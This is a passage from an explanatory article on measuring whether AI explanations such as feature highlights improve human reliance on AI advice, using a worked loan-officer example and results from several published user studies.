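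With highlights, the officers accept six more right recommendations and six more wrong ones. Agreement rises by 12 points, but accuracy stays the same. The gap between their acceptance rates for right and wrong recommendations shrinks, so they have become worse at telling good advice from bad. Using agreement to measure success would miss this, because accepting a wrong recommendation also raises agreement.

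Scores that combine responses to right and wrong advice can also mislead, because if an AI is usually right, people can raise their score just by following it more often. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* measured "appropriate reliance", which credits people for following right advice and overruling wrong advice. Written explanations raised this score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but the researchers warn against taking the rise as evidence of better judgement.

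### What each mistake costs

Accuracy counts rejecting right advice and accepting wrong advice as equally bad, but in lending they rarely are. Suppose that all 100 recommendations are to lend and that, as before, the bank makes £1,000 on a repaid loan and loses £5,000 on a default. Without highlights, the officers lend to 70 people who repay and 10 who default, for a profit of £20,000. With highlights, they lend to 76 who repay and 16 who default, for a loss of £4,000.

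Now suppose all 100 recommendations are to refuse. Without highlights, the officers overrule 10 right refusals and 10 wrong ones, so they lend to 10 people who default and 10 who repay. The bank loses £40,000. With highlights, they overrule only four of each and the bank loses £16,000. The highlights therefore save the bank £24,000, although the same acceptance rates cost it that amount in the first case.

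In the second case, the officers are still worse at telling right advice from wrong. The bank benefits because the officers had been overruling refusals too often, and it would have lost nothing if they had accepted every one. A good test therefore measures how often people follow the AI separately from how well they choose when to follow it.

### Measuring changes of mind

Someone who accepts right advice may simply have had the same answer already. To exclude such cases, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, record a first answer before the AI's advice appears. They then use two ratios, relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR):

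$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{wrong first answers corrected after right advice}}{\text{all wrong first answers followed by right advice}}$$

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{right first answers kept after wrong advice}}{\text{all right first answers followed by wrong advice}}$$

A low RAIR means under-reliance, and a low RSR means over-reliance. Neither ratio measures judgement by itself, because someone who never changes an answer has a perfect RSR and a RAIR of zero. On yes-or-no questions, people switch to wrong advice in a share 1 − RSR of cases, so the difference between the two switching rates is

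$$\text{RAIR} - (1 - \text{RSR}) = \text{RAIR} + \text{RSR} - 1$$

This is zero for anyone who switches without regard to whether the advice is right.

Schemmer and colleagues tested the ratios on 199 online participants, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI was a support vector machine with 86% accuracy, but the researchers chose the 16 reviews so that it classified only half of them correctly. One group saw only the AI's recommendations, and the other also saw LIME highlights.

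| | Recommendation alone | With LIME highlights |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| RSR | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| RAIR + RSR − 1 | 1.5 points | 8.3 points |
| Accuracy before advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |

Schemmer and colleagues take the first group's RSR of 72% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But this group also rejected 70% of the right advice that contradicted them, so they were mostly keeping their first answers. The highlights seem to have made people more selective, which makes this one of the better results for feature attributions. But the evidence is thin. The rise in RAIR was borderline significant (p = 0.05), and the small fall in RSR could be noise. Accuracy changed by 4 points more in the highlight group than in the other (p = 0.02), partly because the highlight group started lower.

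Other displays improve one ratio but worsen the other, as similar images did in the bird experiment of Casolin and colleagues. An experimenter who reported only one ratio could have called the images a success or a failure, depending on which one they chose.

Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate if the person and the AI together outperform either one alone. Whether a group meets this standard depends on which cases the researcher uses. The highlight group scored 56.3%, above the AI's 50% on the chosen reviews but far below the AI's usual 86%. Raees and Papangelis found three main ways of measuring appropriate reliance in the literature, but little research on whether they are valid across fields.

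### How often to follow the AI, and when

Counting accepted mistakes can also suggest the wrong remedy. Lai and Tan's heatmap group was right 72.5% of the time but would have been right about 87% of the time if they had accepted every recommendation, so by that measure they relied on the AI too little. By the earlier calculation, they also accepted about 74% of the AI's wrong recommendations, which on its own looks like severe over-reliance.

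Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, resolve this contradiction by defining the reliance level as the probability that someone follows the AI when it disagrees with them:

$$\gamma = P(\text{final answer} = \text{AI's answer} \mid \text{AI's answer} \neq \text{person's first answer})$$

The appropriate level is that of an ideal reasoner, who knows how likely the AI and the person are to be right in each kind of case and follows whichever is better. The framework then compares four scores:

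- *R*<sub>∅</sub>, the score from always following the AI or always following the person, whichever is better overall.
- *R*, the ideal reasoner's score.
- *R<sup>m</sup>*, the best possible score for someone who follows the AI as often as the real decision-makers do.
- *B*, the real decision-makers' score.

The shortfall from the ideal divides into two parts:

$$\text{reliance loss} = \frac{R - R^m}{R - R_\varnothing} \qquad\qquad \text{discrimination loss} = \frac{R^m - B}{R - R_\varnothing}$$

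Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. Discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases.

Applying these formulas to the invented example requires the officers' first judgements. Suppose the officers and the AI are both right in 60 of the 100 cases, only the AI is right in 20, only the officers are right in 15, and both are wrong in 5. When the AI agrees with the officers, they keep their answer. Of the 35 disagreements, 15 concern applicants with long credit histories, and the AI is right about all 15. The other 20 concern first-time borrowers, and the AI is right about only 5.

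An ideal reasoner follows the AI on borrowers with long histories and the officers on first-time borrowers. She is right in 60 + 15 + 15 = 90 cases, compared with 80 for the AI alone and 75 for the officers alone.

| | Without highlights | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 10 of 20 (50%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| RSR | 10 of 15 (67%) | 4 of 15 (27%) |
| Reliance level | 15 of 35 (43%) | 27 of 35 (77%) |
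| Best possible score at that level | 90 | 84 |
| Actual score | 80 | 80 |
| Reliance loss | 0% | 60% |
| Discrimination loss | 100% | 40% |

Without highlights, the officers switch as often as the ideal reasoner would, but in the wrong files. They need to know that the AI does badly on first-time borrowers. Telling them to trust it more, or to trust it less, would not help. With highlights, they switch so often that even if they chose the best files to switch in, they would get only 84 answers right, so they also need a reason to switch less often.

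The fall in discrimination loss does not mean that the highlights improved the officers' judgement. Someone who accepts every recommendation has no discrimination loss, because they are no longer choosing which ones to accept. Researchers should therefore report both losses and the acceptance rates.

When Guo, Wu and colleagues applied the framework to the law school questions in Bansal and colleagues' experiment, they found that people followed the AI somewhat too often, but that this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of their overall loss in performance came from following the AI on the wrong questions. This weakens the original suggestion that over-reliance kept explanations from helping. In Lai and Tan's data, even an ideal reasoner gained very little from combining people's judgements with the AI's, because the AI was much better. That task could be used to test whether highlights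 bring people closer to the AI's accuracy, but it left almost no room for complementary performance.

The main results rely on a generous upper bound. No two reviews are identical, so an ideal reasoner who knew the data could memorise every right answer. However, a second calculation that grouped similar cases supported the same conclusions. The framework also assumes that people choose between their own answer and the AI's, so it does not suit estimates on a scale, where many people settle on a value in between.

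### What a highlight could add

An experiment can find no benefit because the highlight is poor, because people misuse it, or because the task leaves nothing to improve. The three values of Guo, Ustun and Hullman, introduced earlier with the loan file, help separate these possibilities. As formulas, they are

$$\text{theoretic value} = R_X - R_\varnothing$$

$$\text{human-complementary value} = R_X - R_{A^H}$$

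$$\text{behavioral value} = B_{\text{with}} - B_{\text{without}}$$

Here *R<sub>X</sub>* is the ideal reasoner's score with all the features. *R*<sub>∅</sub> is her score from the best fixed action, such as refusing everyone. *R<sub>A<sup>H</sup></sub>* is her score if she sees only the decision the person made without the explanation. The two *B* terms are real people's average scores with and without the explanation.

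A researcher can estimate the theoretic value from past cases before recruiting participants, and the human-complementary value from a pilot study without explanations. If either is close to zero, the full experiment is unlikely to show a benefit.

The human-complementary value measures missing information, so it is better for finding information that people lack than information they misuse. For example, an officer who always did the opposite of what she should would count as perfectly informed, because an ideal reasoner could reverse every decision she made. The value would be zero, even though a display that corrected her reasoning would help her greatly.

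The behavioral value can also exceed the theoretic value. An officer who lends to everyone costs the bank £200 per applicant. If the bars led her to the best policy, which earns £336, the measured improvement would be £536, although the whole file is worth only £336 to an ideal reasoner. Guo, Ustun and Hullman take such a result as a sign that the task is badly designed, because people might have improved just as much after learning how many applicants default.

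All three values depend on the payoffs, which researchers may not know. Doctors, for example, may consider a missed disease worse in a young patient than in an old one. Guo, Ustun and Hullman suggest calculating the value at every threshold at which a decision-maker might switch between actions, then reporting the lowest. The range needs to cover only thresholds that someone might hold. No applicant in the loan file has a risk below 7.7% or above 75%, so a lender whose threshold lay outside that range would treat every applicant alike and gain nothing from the file.

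### Why highlights helped in one task and not another

Guo, Ustun and Hullman applied their measures to two earlier experiments. In Lai and Tan's, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake, and in Bansal and colleagues', they judged whether reviews were positive or negative. The table shows the change in accuracy when people saw highlights as well as the AI's recommendation, with 0.10 meaning 10 percentage points.

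| Task | Highlighted words | Change in accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | Most important to the AI | +0.10 | 0.07 to 0.13 |
| Fake hotel reviews | Random | +0.07 | 0.03 to 0.10 |
| Book reviews | Supporting the AI's answer | +0.01 | 0.00 to 0.02 |
| Book reviews | Supporting each answer | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.01 |
| Beer reviews | Supporting the AI's answer | −0.01 | −0.02 to 0.00 |
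| Beer reviews | Supporting each answer | −0.02 | −0.03 to −0.01 |

The paper calls the heatmaps in the first row LIME, but its appendix describes them as highlighting the ten words with the largest weights in the AI's linear model, as does Lai and Tan's account.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman attribute the contrast to what people already knew. Without explanations, people's judgements of fake reviews captured only about a fifth of the information available in the text. The real heatmaps could supply part of the rest, and so could the similar reviews that Lai and Tan showed to another group. People can already tell whether a book review is positive, so most of the highlights in that task added almost nothing to their judgements. The researchers say their method would have predicted this failure, although they did the calculation after the results were known.

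In the second row of the table, random colours brought about seven-tenths of the improvement seen with real highlights. Random colours carry no information about whether a review is fake, so missing information cannot explain that result. A simpler explanation is that both displays made people follow the AI more. By the earlier formula, accepting about 9.5 points more of this AI's advice, right and wrong alike, would produce the whole 7-point gain even if people's judgement did not improve. In Bansal and colleagues' study, the AI was only about as accurate as people were, so following it more often could not help much.

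The 3-point difference between the real and random heatmaps is the best estimate of how much the choice of highlighted words contributed. The two confidence intervals overlap widely, so the true difference could be zero.

### Cheaper measures

Experiments with decision-makers are slow and expensive, so researchers often instead measure whether highlights are faithful or plausible, whether people say they trust the AI, or whether people can predict its answers. These substitutes are useful only if they correlate with better decisions.

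In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) tested this for three automatic scores that researchers commonly use to rank heatmaps. In their main experiment, 320 online participants saw photographs labeled by ResNet-34, an image-recognition network, and decided whether each label was right. Half saw a wide range of objects and animals from the ImageNet collection, and the other half saw dogs of 120 breeds.

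Everyone saw the network's confidence. One group saw nothing else, and four others also saw one of these displays:

- **GradCAM**, a heatmap calculated from the network's last convolutional layer.
- **Extremal Perturbation**, a heatmap of the small set of pixels that keeps the network's confidence highest.
- **Object finder**, a heatmap from a separate program that marks the most prominent object and ignores the network that chose the label.
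- **Similar images**, three training photographs with the same label.

The automatic scores compare a heatmap with a box that a person drew around the object. One checks whether the heatmap's strongest point lies inside the box, another measures how much the two areas overlap, and the last checks whether the overlap is more than half. The correlations between these scores and people's accuracy were between 0.15 and 0.22 for GradCAM on ImageNet, and between −0.12 and 0.07 for GradCAM on dogs and for Extremal Perturbation on both sets of photographs.

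These weak correlations are a good reason not to choose a heatmap by its score, but they don't prove that the scores are useless. Only about two people judged each photograph with each display, so accuracy on a single photograph is very noisy, which pulls any correlation towards zero. Nguyen and colleagues also used only photographs that the network had labelled correctly, so the result doesn't show whether a well-placed heatmap helps people notice an error. The scores measure whether a heatmap matches what a person would mark, so they test plausibility more than faithfulness.

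The object finder gives some evidence about faithfulness because it does not use the network, so its heatmaps cannot describe the network's reasoning. The table shows how often people judged unaltered photographs correctly. The "usual mix" columns weight the results by how often each kind of photograph occurs in the original collection, using figures from the study's appendix.

| Display | ImageNet, label right | ImageNet, label wrong | ImageNet, usual mix | Dogs, label right | Dogs, label wrong | Dogs, usual mix |
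|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 85.6% | 60.8% | 84.8% | 75.1% | 41.7% | 76.5% |
| GradCAM | 89.1% | 59.4% | 88.8% | 77.9% | 39.5% | 79.8% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 86.7% | 60.3% | 88.0% | 79.0% | 32.5% | 76.0% |
| Object finder | 83.8% | 60.4% | 86.9% | 71.2% | 46.2% | 75.0% |
| Similar images | 89.3% | 63.3% | 88.2% | 79.6% | 33.0% | 82.9% |

In the usual mix on ImageNet, people with the object finder did about 2 points better than people who saw only confidence, half the advantage of people with GradCAM. The differences between the three heatmaps were not statistically significant in the full ImageNet experiment, which also included photographs altered to fool the network. A heatmap can apparently help without being faithful. Faithfulness still matters for finding faults in the model, but it does not guarantee better decisions.

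Whether people did better than the AI alone also depended on the set of photographs. Nguyen and colleagues had the AI accept a label whenever the network's confidence was above a fixed threshold. This rule was right 80.8% of the time on ImageNet, less often than any group of people. On dogs it was right 81.1% of the time, more often than every group except the one shown similar images. Most participants knew too little about dog breeds to do better than the rule.

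Stated trust also predicts behaviour poorly. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they would rely on the AI did follow its advice more often, but their answers explained only 18% of the variation in how often people did so. People who used the underlying evidence in their decisions tended to report less reliance, so a designer who tried to maximise stated reliance might discourage people from checking the evidence. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, average trust was 4.45 out of 7 without highlights and 4.40 with them, so a trust survey would not have detected the change in behaviour.

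Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) warn about such measures in *Proxy tasks and subjective measures can be misleading in evaluating explainable AI systems*. A common proxy task is to predict the AI's answer, but people who do this well may not make better decisions, as Casolin and colleagues' bird experiment showed with the similar images.

### Designing the experiment

Researchers testing highlights in lending should use real loan files and ask officers for the decision they would normally make. They should also specify what each outcome is worth. Schemmer and colleagues paid 12 cents for every right answer, so both kinds of mistake cost participants the same. A bank with the payoffs used here could pay its officers a bonus in proportion to each loan's profit or loss, and report results in pounds as well as accuracy.

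A bank knows the outcome only for the loans it approved, so testing officers only on past files with known outcomes would leave out most of the applicants whom earlier officers thought risky. The bank could reduce this bias by approving a small random sample of the applicants it would otherwise refuse, if it can afford the losses.

The experiment also needs several groups for comparison:

| Comparison | Question it answers |
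|---|---|
| Officers alone and AI alone | What would the team have to beat? |
| Recommendation alone against officers alone | What does the AI's answer contribute? |
| Placebo highlights against recommendation alone | What does the look of an explanation contribute? |
| Real highlights against placebo highlights | What does the choice of features contribute? |

A good placebo looks as sensible as the real display, and random colours often don't. Nguyen and colleagues' object finder is a better example, although it could still help people by drawing their attention to the object. In lending, a placebo could highlight entries that loan officers consider important but that had little effect on the model's output for that applicant. Researchers should tell the officers about the placebo afterwards and should not use it on live applications.

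If the software normally shows the AI's confidence, every group that receives a recommendation should see it too. Otherwise researchers may credit the highlights for information that the confidence score alone could provide.

The bank should assign officers to groups individually instead of by branch, to avoid the weakness of the employment counsellor study, which randomised only six job centres.

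Results should show separately how often officers accept right and wrong recommendations. Measuring how often they accept wrong ones takes many decisions, because a good AI makes few mistakes. Suppose highlights raise the acceptance of wrong advice from 50% to 60%. A study needs about 385 wrong recommendations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this increase at the usual 5% significance level. If the AI is right 80% of the time, that requires over 1,900 decisions per group. The study needs even more because one officer's decisions tend to resemble each other.

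Researchers often save effort by including extra AI mistakes, as Schemmer and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues did, but this can reverse the overall result. When half the labels on unaltered dog photographs were wrong, people who saw similar images were right 56.7% of the time, compared with 58.3% for people who saw only the AI's confidence. With the usual mix of right and wrong labels, the people who saw similar images were more than 6 points ahead. If researchers report results separately for cases where the AI is right and cases where it is wrong, readers can calculate the overall result for an AI of any accuracy. That calculation assumes that people treat an AI the same way however often it errs, so the final test should use the mix of cases that officers will meet at work.

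A single session cannot show whether the effect lasts. Officers may stop looking at the bars after a month, or learn from them and no longer need them. Neither Schemmer and colleagues nor Nguyen and colleagues told participants during the main task whether their answers were right, so people had little chance to learn when to trust the AI. A longer study could follow Bauer and colleagues' investor experiment, in which people decided without help, then with the display, then without it again. The bank could repeat the last stage some months later and give only half the officers feedback on their decisions.

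The last stage should also include a type of loan that the officers did not see with highlights. If highlights on car loans make officers worse at judging mortgages, the bank should subtract that loss from any gain on car loans.
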